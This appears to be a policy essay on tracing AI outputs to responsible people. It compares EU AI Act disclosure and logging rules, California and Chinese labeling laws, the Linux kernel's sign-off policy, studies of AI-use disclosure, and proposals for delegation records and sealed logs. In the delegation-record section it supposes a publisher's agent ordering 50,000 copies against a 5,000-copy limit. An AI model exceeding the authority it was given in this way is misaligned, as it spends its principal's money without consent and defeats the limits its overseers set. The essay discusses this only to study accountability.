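Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose when they use AI to generate deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing, or text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers do not have to label the text if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exception covers only text, although Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) seems to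 extend it to deepfakes.

The leaflet would probably count as text on a matter of public interest. The department head approved it and the hospital is responsible for what it publishes, so the hospital could leave off the label even if the AI system had written every word. Approval alone would not give the hospital copyright in those words.

A patient would therefore learn less about the AI system's part in a reviewed leaflet than in an unreviewed one. That makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers about unchecked text, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the leaflet was produced.

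Article 50(4) does not expressly require a record of the review. The hospital needs one mainly to show a regulator that the exception applied. For guidance, it can use a code of practice, released in final form on June 10, 2026. Independent experts drew up the code, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). The code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

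The first draft of the code, from December 2025, asked publishers relying on the exception to keep a short file. The file would identify who held editorial responsibility, describe how the organization reviews text, and record the approval date and the approved version. The final code may have changed these details. Such a file would be more useful than a copyright certificate for tracing the leaflet, because it links a dated decision to a particular version of the text. But the responsible party can be an organization, so the file might not name the department head. It would also stay with the hospital unless a regulator or a court asked for it.

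Nor would the file show how carefully anyone had read the leaflet, and the Act does not define how thorough a review must be.

Article 50(4) has applied since August 2, 2026. The July amendments did not defer it, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. They did give providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026, to comply with Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Editorial review does not cancel the provider's duty to mark the text, so the leaflet's text could leave the AI system with a hidden mark and reach patients without a visible label. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small businesses.

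### Remote biometric identification

A remote biometric identification system recognizes people from a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. The AI Act classifies these systems as high-risk, along with many used in hiring, education and lending.

Suppose police are looking for a missing boy, and a system finds a match for his photograph in footage from a railway station. Under Article 14(5), they may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12(3) requires the system to be able to log four things:

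- when each use of the system started and ended
- the database it searched
- the input that produced a match, in this case the image of the boy's face
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This is the EU rule that comes closest to tracing an AI output back to human decisions. It covers outputs that someone is about to act on and requires a record of the people whose agreement allowed the action. Nobody has to work out the human share of the result, because the system produced the match and the two officers confirmed it.

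The log would still contain little about what the officers did, because Article 12(3) does not require it to record their reasons, how long they looked, or whether one of them hesitated. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and an automatic log entry for each check could be enough. The record could therefore be the same whether the officers made careful comparisons or clicked through in a hurry.

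The two-person check also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses of the technology. The check does not apply in these areas if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A country that took this view could drop the second officer, and the log might then contain fewer names, or none.

The public would not see these records. When police use such a system to search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26(10) requires them to document each use in the police file and show that record on request to the authorities that supervise AI products and data protection. A person the system wrongly identified might have trouble finding out who confirmed the match. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer asked a Finnish bank which employees had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the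 dates and purposes of the searches, but generally not to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. The police follow a separate data protection law, but a court could well take a similar view of officers' names.

### Deployers' logs and the new dates

Every high-risk system, not just biometric ones, must be able to record events automatically. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If a rejected job applicant takes a year to find a lawyer, the logs may already have been deleted.

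A deployer must also assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system. But only the biometric rule requires that logs be able to record who those people are. If an employer uses AI to rank job applicants and a recruiter accepts the ranking, the system's log could meet the Act's requirements without naming the recruiter.

The rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Articles 12(3), 14(5) and 26 therefore do not yet apply in December 2026. Even after those dates, the Act gives systems already on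 the market a grace period.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California requires a record of the AI system rather than the person using it. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, and the state amended it on September 30 through Senate Bill 1000, which applied at once. Under the enacted text, published by CalMatters, anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California must, where technically feasible, put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio it creates or alters. The disclosure must convey, directly or through a link:

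- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

Senate Bill 1000 added the last item. It also extended the law to small providers. The original law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors.

Text is outside the disclosure rule, so the words of the hospital's leaflet would need no record. Pictures that someone had only cropped, resized, sharpened or recolored would not need one either, because the law exempts "minor modifications". The exemption resembles the Copyright Office's de minimis rule but is more precise, because it lists eight types of change. Removing a speck of dust with a generative tool is not on the list, so a photograph edited this way would probably need a disclosure that AI had altered it. That disclosure would at least be more accurate than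 Meta's "Made with AI" label.

Each provider must offer a free tool that lets people check whether its system created or altered a file. If someone uploaded one of Maria Lopez's generated cats, the tool could show which system made it and when, but it would not normally show that Lopez had asked for it.

The original law, as set out in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, barred the tool from showing "personal provenance data", meaning personal information or device details that someone could link to a particular user. Under Senate Bill 1000, the tool can show personal information only if the person expressly consents, and the provider must first warn them that they cannot withdraw the information from copies already in circulation. Lopez could therefore choose to have her name shown, while somebody who made a fraudulent video would presumably decline.

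The unique identifier might still lead to the user who requested the video if the provider had kept a list matching identifiers to accounts. Investigators might obtain that list through the courts. But the disclosure provisions do not require a provider to keep one, and they also limit what a company may do with personal information from files that people submit to its tool.

A provider that breaks the disclosure rules owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative*, the Act will extend to large online platforms and sites that host AI models in January 2027, and to makers of cameras and other recording devices in January 2028.

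### China's labeling measures

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Providers must add a visible or audible label to many kinds of content that could confuse or mislead people. They must also record in the file's metadata that AI generated the content, along with the provider's name or code and a content number.

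Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms also check for it. If a platform finds the hidden information, it labels the post as AI-generated. If it finds none but the user declares AI use, it labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, usually accepts an applicant's statement without looking for evidence in the file.

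The labels do not name the user, but Chinese law makes the user easier to identify than California law does. Separate rules on AI-generated media, in force since 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number. The labeling measures let providers supply content without a visible label to users who ask for it, after making those users responsible for labeling it. Providers must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content.

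Lopez's readers would see only that her cat was AI-generated, while the provider might be able to identify her for the authorities. The provider's record would show who received the picture, but if Lopez had asked for it on behalf of a publisher, the record would not show who at the publisher decided to print it. The measures set no penalties of their own and leave violations to regulators acting under other laws.

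### The Linux kernel's sign-off

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has rules about AI use and responsibility. They are project policy rather than law, but anyone who wants to contribute code to the kernel must follow them.

Each change to the Linux kernel, called a patch, needs a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name and email address. By adding the line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. The maintainers, who look after different parts of the kernel, add their own lines as they pass the patch along. Anyone can read the chain of names in the kernel's public history.

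*AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because "only humans can legally certify" the statement that the line represents. A person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the license, sign off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An AI assistant may find a bug and write the fix but must never send anything itself.

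A sign-off is only a line of text, so an agent could type it in a person's name. That person would still have to answer for the patch or explain how the line got there, which gives contributors a reason to monitor their agents.

Until recently, contributors also had to disclose AI assistance in a separate "Assisted-by" tag that named the AI tool and model version. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), because naming models gave AI companies "free advertising" and added little useful information. Jonathan Corbet, who posted the proposal in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches.

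Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested recording what the model had been used for, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". If the tag listed only tests, a reader could infer that a person had designed and written the rest, which they couldn't infer from the model's name alone. By September the documentation had the short tag without these details.

The following month, Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of 18,533 changes in a forthcoming version had the tag. Developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it.

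The 10 percent figure is not a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the other changes involved AI. The contributors tagged about a fifth of their AI-assisted patches if half of all changes involved AI, but four-fifths if only an eighth did. Either way, a maintainer can't conclude from a missing tag that a person wrote the code.

In July, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, opposed removing the tag, which he called useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel (mailing-list discussion, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, 2026). By October he supported its removal. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) described the decision as certain to proceed, and the current documentation no longer mentions the tag.

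Maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they agreed that the information could go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but a cover letter does not normally become part of the code's permanent history, so someone who finds a bug years later would have to search the mailing-list archive for that information.

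Under the kernel's separate guidelines on tool-generated content, which still apply, contributors who make substantial use of a tool should explain which parts it affected and include the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code. The guidelines exempt minor help such as spelling corrections and automatic renaming. This is much more than the Copyright Office asks for, though it is hard to check whether contributors comply.

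Removing the tag takes away a clue that a contributor registering a recent patch, or a company accused of copying one, might have wanted. LPAR, a blog, overstates the effect when it argues that the removal will make it impossible to claim copyright in the kernel, and therefore to enforce the license that keeps Linux open. Most of the kernel's code is older than AI coding tools, and contributors keep their copyright in what they wrote themselves. The tag also did not identify which lines came from a model.

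Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks developers should understand their code and that the tools they use do not matter. The project now uses several AI models to review each patch, according to Posch, but their reviews do not replace the human sign-off. Removing the tag has made it harder to find out whether AI wrote a piece of code, but no harder to find the person who took responsibility for it.

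### The rules compared

Only the biometric rule and the kernel's sign-off attach people's names to a decision to use an output. Both require someone to act before the output takes effect, since the officers must confirm the match and a contributor must submit the patch. California's hidden disclosures and China's metadata need no such step, so software can add them to millions of files, but they do not record anyone's decision to use the output.

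The table shows the rules as they stood in December 2026. The two marked with an asterisk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Named person | Verification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright registration | Registering a work with more than de minimis AI-generated material | Brief statement of what a person created and what the claim excludes | Usually the author, who may be an employer or anonymous; someone must certify the application | Examiner reads the filing; opponents can investigate in court | Refusal or loss of the registration's benefits; fine of up to $2,500 for a knowing falsehood |
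| EU exception for reviewed text | Publishing AI-generated text on a matter of public interest without a label | Evidence of human review and editorial responsibility | A person or organization | Regulators can ask for evidence | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| EU biometric logs* | Using a remote biometric identification system | Times, database, matching input and verifiers | The people who verified the match | Two people check the match, with exceptions; authorities can inspect records | Same maximum for companies; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
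| EU deployers' logs* | Using any high-risk system | Automatically recorded events, kept for at least six months | Not generally required | Authorities can inspect records | Same as for biometric logs |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A publicly available AI system creates or alters an image, video or audio | Provider, system, version, time, identifier, and whether AI created or altered the file | No; the tool may show a user's details with consent | Anyone can use the provider's free tool | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
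| China's labeling measures | Generating or posting AI content | Visible labels where required; hidden provider details and content number | Not in the label; providers verify users' identities separately | Platforms check metadata and look for other signs of AI | Penalties under other laws |
| Linux kernel | Submitting a patch | Sign-off; account of substantial tool use | The contributor and the maintainers who pass the patch on | Maintainers review the code but cannot reliably detect AI use | Rejection of the patch |

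## Whether a disclosure duty would make AI outputs traceable

The EU, China and California each regulate particular kinds of AI output, and the Linux kernel's rules apply to a single project. A broader law could extend copyright applicants' existing disclosure duty to every deployed output, meaning any text, image, code or action from an AI system that someone puts to use.

### Proposals for a wider duty

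No one appears to have proposed exactly this law. The closest proposal is in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright Office as Pivot Between Copyright Holders and AI-Service Providers*, a blog post about checking copyright applications. It argues that a copyright office should not have to rely on applicants' honesty, and that it would burden authors to record how they made every work. It suggests that AI companies could instead give the office access to everything their systems generate, and examiners could compare each application with the stored outputs.

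Such a search would probably have found Maria Lopez's generated cats. It would miss pictures from models run on personal computers, and perhaps generated pictures that the applicant had altered heavily. It would also give a government agency access to everyone's chatbot conversations. Examiners would look up an output only if somebody tried to register it.

*Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, a 2025 article by the law professor Jacob Noti-Victor, is about art and entertainment. It begins with Marvel's 2023 series *Secret Invasion*, whose director revealed that AI had generated the opening credits. After a public outcry, Marvel insisted that no artist had lost a job because of it. Copyright law already gives other studios a reason to keep quiet about AI, and an outcry like this gives them another.

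Noti-Victor considers a law that would require disclosure but thinks existing doctrines may be politically easier to use. One is copyright misuse, under which a court can refuse to enforce a copyright if its owner has claimed material that belongs to the public. A studio that passed off generated pictures as human work could be unable to enforce its rights even in the parts people made.

Some courts already require lawyers to make a statement about AI use in their filings. After an attorney filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas ordered attorneys to certify either that no part of a filing relied on generative AI or that someone had verified the AI-drafted language with traditional legal research tools. Hella cites this order in *Mandatory AI Disclosures* to argue for a uniform disclosure rule.

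Other writers would require less disclosure. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) calls the Copyright Office's itemized disclaimer unreasonable and proposes replacing it with a checklist on which applicants confirm that AI was substantially involved. Cooper (2025), in *The AI Authorship Distraction*, argues that artists use generative AI in so many ways that disclosing it "discloses nothing". A ticked box, for example, would not show whether a novelist asked AI for synonyms or for the whole novel.

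### The case for a general duty

Judge Starr's order already has most of what a general disclosure duty would need. Under a similar rule, the hospital would have to keep a statement about its medicine leaflet, with the name of the person responsible and a sentence or two on what the AI system did and how staff checked the result. The hospital would have to correct the statement if it proved wrong, and anyone who knowingly signed a false one would face a penalty.

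At present, a hospital that releases an unchecked AI-drafted leaflet may not have made any false statement about how it was produced. If a manager has signed a statement that two pharmacists checked every dose, but no pharmacist was on duty that week, an investigator can use the staff schedule to prove the statement false without knowing anything about language models. Having to sign also gives the manager a reason to get the doses checked first.

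A statement of this kind takes little effort to write and requires no technical standard. If someone takes a screenshot of an output, the copy loses its signed manifest, but the statement remains in the hospital's files. The U.S. Copyright Office defends its own disclaimer requirement partly by arguing that a brief, high-level entry is enough for courts and the public to rely on the register. Applicants have mostly accepted the requirement, but they are asking the Office for something in return.

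### How many outputs a register could cover

The U.S. Copyright Office received 510,003 claims in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2025*. A chatbot with a million users who each asked it one question a day would produce that many outputs in about twelve hours.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, classified 9.1 percent of them as partly or wholly AI-generated, or about 17,000 articles in three months. By comparison, the Copyright Office took about three years to register some 7,000 works with disclosed AI-generated material.

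Examination is also slow. At the end of fiscal year 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office took an average of 2.5 months to process a claim, while weather reports, the newspaper topic with the most detected AI use, are out of date within a day.

However, a general duty would not need examiners, and one filing could cover many outputs. In the same year, the Office also recorded 12,310 transfers of ownership and similar documents, relating to 5.7 million works, and it processed those submitted online in three days on average. A hospital could likewise file one statement for a thousand leaflets, but that statement would describe the hospital's usual procedure and could not be used to identify who released the leaflet with the wrong dose.

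The harder problem is that whoever deploys an AI output usually has little motive to disclose how it was made. Lopez registers her book because she may want to sue a toy company. A bank that sends a customer an AI-written letter refusing a loan has no interest in owning the letter, and an honest account of how the bank reached its decision might help the customer sue.

Lawmakers could create a different reward, for example by presuming that a company with an accurate record had taken reasonable care. This would resemble the registration certificate, which also gives its owner an advantage in court. But it would motivate only companies that expect to end up in court, and it might favor those that are better at keeping records than at checking outputs.

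### Declared and detected AI use

Scientific journals have already tried requiring disclosure without rewarding it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals. About 70 percent had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. A full-text search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing.

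Other researchers have compared disclosures with the results of AI detectors. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, did so for 7,251 articles in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, and *AI and the research assistant* (2026) did so for economics working papers. Russell and colleagues read 200 of their flagged newspaper articles to look for disclosures.

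| Study | Material | Disclosures among texts with signs of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Journal papers, early 2025 | About 1 in 40 (estimated from group totals) |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | *JAMA Network Open*, January 2022 to March 2025 | 6 of 195 |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspapers, summer 2025 | 7 of 200 |
| *AI and the research assistant* | Economics working papers after 2022 | About 1 in 8 |

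These figures do not measure dishonesty, because some flagged authors used no AI and others used it only for light editing that they had no duty to disclose. The detector that Wolfrath and colleagues used flagged up to 2.2 percent of a month's articles even before chatbots were popular. Most of the newspapers also had no rule for authors to break, since 186 of the 200 had no public policy on AI. But disclosure was rare in all four studies, and detector errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

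The detectors also missed many people who had disclosed their AI use. They flagged only six of the 15 medical articles that disclosed AI writing assistance. Only about one in seven economists who disclosed AI use had a flagged paper, because most had used AI on their data or code and not their prose. A regulator who relied on a detector to enforce the duty would therefore accuse some innocent authors and overlook much of the AI use that matters most.

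People disclose AI use far more often when a form includes a question about it. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that the share of engineering articles with a disclosure rose from 1.1 percent in 2024 to 3.7 percent in 2025, mostly at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 64 percent of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that encouraged authors to add a section on AI use. The rate was 40 percent at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference where authors could use a checklist.

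The content of these disclosures was less encouraging. Almost all the ICLR statements mentioned polishing the text, a use that the 109 researchers Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought rarely needed disclosure. About 2 percent mentioned generating synthetic data, which the same researchers thought most needed disclosure, although this use may have been less common. A three-paragraph statement that a detector classified as AI-generated appeared word for word in 95 unrelated submissions. It said that the authors "take full responsibility" for their manuscript.

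People may not complete a disclosure form even when it is mandatory. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) reports that 74 percent of students at one UK business school did not complete the required AI declaration on their coursework coversheets. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of disclosure in research papers, participants often described disclosure as an "honour" system, and one wanted the form to explain how anyone would check the answer.

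The Copyright Office cannot reject an application just because the disclaimer is blank, since most works have nothing to exclude. A general disclosure duty could avoid this weakness by requiring a yes or no answer, because a false "no" would be a lie and harder to explain as an oversight than a blank.

### What honest people lose

In 13 experiments described in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people who said they had used AI seemed less trustworthy. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, including legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Schilke and Reimann's journal article, *The transparency dilemma* (2025), reports that making disclosure mandatory did not prevent the loss of trust.

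Trust could fall furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, so disclosing it is safer for people who expect to be caught. However, the detection studies suggest that few people are caught.

Fiction faces a similar penalty. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, reports that participants rated writing an average of 6.2 percent lower when they believed AI had produced it. That is a small drop in one reader's opinion, but it could matter to an author competing for the last place on a publisher's list.

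The loss depends on what people disclose and how. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to 69 readers with machine-learning expertise. The readers were confident that they could tell which abstracts a model had written, but they could not do so reliably. They gave their highest ratings to abstracts written by a person and edited by a model.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure reduced trust and subscriptions, but both kinds led readers to check the sources more often. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a disclosure as brief as those the Copyright Office accepts may do an author little harm. However, tracing an output requires the details that a brief disclosure leaves out.

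*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) explains why a voluntary system tends to fail in these conditions. Readers can't identify the people who hide their AI use, so they penalize only those who admit it. Some of those people then stop admitting it, which makes the remaining disclosures a less reliable guide to who uses AI. Strict bans make this worse, because a reviewer who has used AI despite a journal's ban can't disclose it without admitting a violation.

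A legal duty to disclose would help only if it were enforced against people who did not disclose. This occasionally happens in copyright cases, because a defendant has money at stake and can demand the copyright owner's files. With most AI outputs, nobody has a comparable reason to investigate until someone is harmed.

### What a reviewer's name proves

Even an honest statement may name someone who decided very little. In the newspaper study, Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41 percent of the articles that the detector classified as wholly AI-generated. Nobody outside the newsrooms knows how many of these articles an editor had read. If editors did read them, their approval did little to keep invented claims out of print.

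In a 2023 experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent. All of them were qualified and had looked at the images, so they could truthfully have signed a statement that they had reviewed the result.

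The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure to protect the system and the company behind it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes a related unfairness, in which people take full responsibility for AI-assisted work but have to share the credit with the system.

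Suppose the hospital gives a nurse 300 AI-drafted letters to approve in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 96 seconds for each letter, including the time needed to open the patient's file. If the nurse signs a letter with a dangerous mistake, the record created under a disclosure rule would correctly show who signed it but mislead readers about who was responsible, because the manager who set the quota made the decision that mattered.

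This is a good reason to name the right person rather than nobody. According to *What Makes Creation Human?*, an author should be able to defend a work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. The same test works for reviewers. A nurse who can hold back a letter and ask for more time can answer for it. If the hospital would discipline her for falling behind, her signature shows only that the letter appeared on her screen.

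### Agents and delegation records

An AI agent's work may have no human reviewer. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching for suppliers, sending emails and placing an order, and people use one because they do not want to approve each step. The human decision comes earlier, when someone gives the agent the task and access to the accounts it needs.

A delegation record documents that earlier decision. It identifies the agent and the person or organization it acts for, called the principal. It also sets out what the agent may do, with any limits and an expiry date. The principal signs the record with a cryptographic key. Other companies' software can check the signature and the limits before it accepts an instruction from the agent, then store a copy of the record with the transaction.

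For example, Lopez's publisher could authorize an agent to order up to 5,000 copies of her book, for no more than $20,000, from any of three printers before the end of the month. If the agent orders 50,000 copies, the record shows that it exceeded its authority and that the printer should have refused. If it orders 5,000 copies from a file with page 4 upside down, the order can be traced to the publisher, but the record cannot show whether anyone there had opened the file.

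The record also cannot show why the agent chose one printer over another, which would require a process log. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, investigators cannot trace that part further unless the second agent receives its own record, which would have the same limits. A thief with the publisher's key could sign a valid record. And a broad instruction such as "handle the launch" would authorize almost every act, so investigators could trace everything to the publisher without finding a decision about any of it.

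In *AICID*, Vidal and Monperrus (2026) propose a public register for "AI scientists", agents that write research papers. Their earlier experiment, Project Rachel, showed the need for one. In it, an AI system with its own scholarly identity published more than a dozen papers and collected citations, and a journal editor invited it to review someone else's work.

The proposal would give every AI scientist a permanent identifier, linked to the name and version of its model and to at least one human operator. The operator would have to log in with an ORCID, an identifier that more than 25 million researchers already have. If a paper contained fabricated data, a journal could look up the operator. A prototype of the register is online.

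The AICID register would record whose agent wrote a paper, which a copyright certificate does not do for AI-generated material. But the register has no field for what the operator allowed the agent to do or whether the operator read the paper. Its link to a human is only as reliable as the ORCID behind it, and the proposal says an email confirmation can be enough to get one. Vidal and Monperrus also mention an AI-generated article that someone published under a real researcher's name without his knowledge. Someone doing that is unlikely to have registered the agent first.

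### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A disclosure can reveal more than its author intends. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosing AI translation may reveal that a researcher is not a native English speaker, which could bias peer review. They suggest hiding such disclosures until the review is over. Public records of who approved each AI output could also expose nurses or police officers to harassment.

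Companies also have commercial objections. A firm may have spent months refining the instructions it gives a model, and a competitor could quickly copy them from a public log. Jason Allen refused to give the Copyright Office his prompts partly for commercial reasons.

Most of these objections are to publication, so a sealed log would meet them. It could work like this:

1. The hospital keeps the full log of the leaflet and sends only its hash to an outside service, which records the date.
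2. If a patient sues, a judge orders the hospital to produce the log, and can restrict it to the lawyers and an independent expert.
3. The expert computes the hash again. If it matches, nobody has changed the log since that date.

The Copyright Office already accepts something similar from software companies, which may black out trade secrets in the source code they deposit.

A hospital could seal a log that was already false, or later claim to have lost it. Courts would need to treat a missing log as evidence against whoever had to keep it, because otherwise that party could benefit from losing it. Sealing also doesn't help people who never sue, such as a patient who suspects a mistake but can't afford a lawyer.

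Cost is a reason to limit the duty to outputs that can do harm. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) proposes scaling disclosure in medical papers to the risk, because a yes-or-no statement treats language editing like help with interpreting data. Mohapatra and Pruthi similarly divide research tasks into mandatory, recommended and optional disclosures. Under either approach, the hospital would keep a record for a leaflet about doses but not for the cafeteria menu. Outputs are hard to sort by type, however, because even a menu can contain allergy warnings, and an error in those could do harm.

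### A minimal record for the picture book

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) observes that a bare statement of AI use may lead readers to think less of a work before they can see how anyone verified it. A more useful record would concentrate on the checking and the decision that followed. Suppose Ruth Adler, an editorial director, approves Lopez's picture book for printing. Her record could be this short:

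| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Print 5,000 copies from the file dated November 12 (hash attached), with twelve AI-generated illustrations, one partly repainted |
| Who decided | Ruth Adler, editorial director |
| Evidence | Read the full proof; compared page 9 with the original image; had page 4 replaced because the cat had five legs; did not check whether the pictures resemble other artists' work |
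| Power to refuse | Could delay or cancel printing without anyone's approval; had the proof for six days |

Adler would not appear in the copyright register, because she created none of the expression, and she would not appear in a log of Lopez's work on the pictures either. Her record contains no prompts and no estimate of how much of the book a human made. If an illustrator complains that the lighthouse on page 7 copies a painting, Lopez's log may help in tracing where the lighthouse came from. Adler's record shows who released the book and that she had not checked it for copying.

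The form should include a question about what people did not check, because they seldom volunteer it. The last field also needs a specific answer, because almost anyone can claim to have had the power to refuse. Emails could contradict Adler's claim of six days. The replaced page 4 is better evidence of her authority than her job title. If the sales department had already booked the printer and given her twenty minutes, the record should also name the head of sales.

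The publisher would keep this record private and send its hash to an outside service. If Adler later learned about the painting, she would add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place, so a court could see what she knew when the book went to print.

One decision covers all 5,000 copies, which keeps the cost low. If the publisher also launched a chatbot that made up a new story about the cat for every child, nobody would read each story before a child did. Adler could record only the decision to launch the chatbot, the test stories she had read, and who could switch it off. A parent with a complaint about one frightening story could trace it only to the launch decision, because no person had chosen that story.
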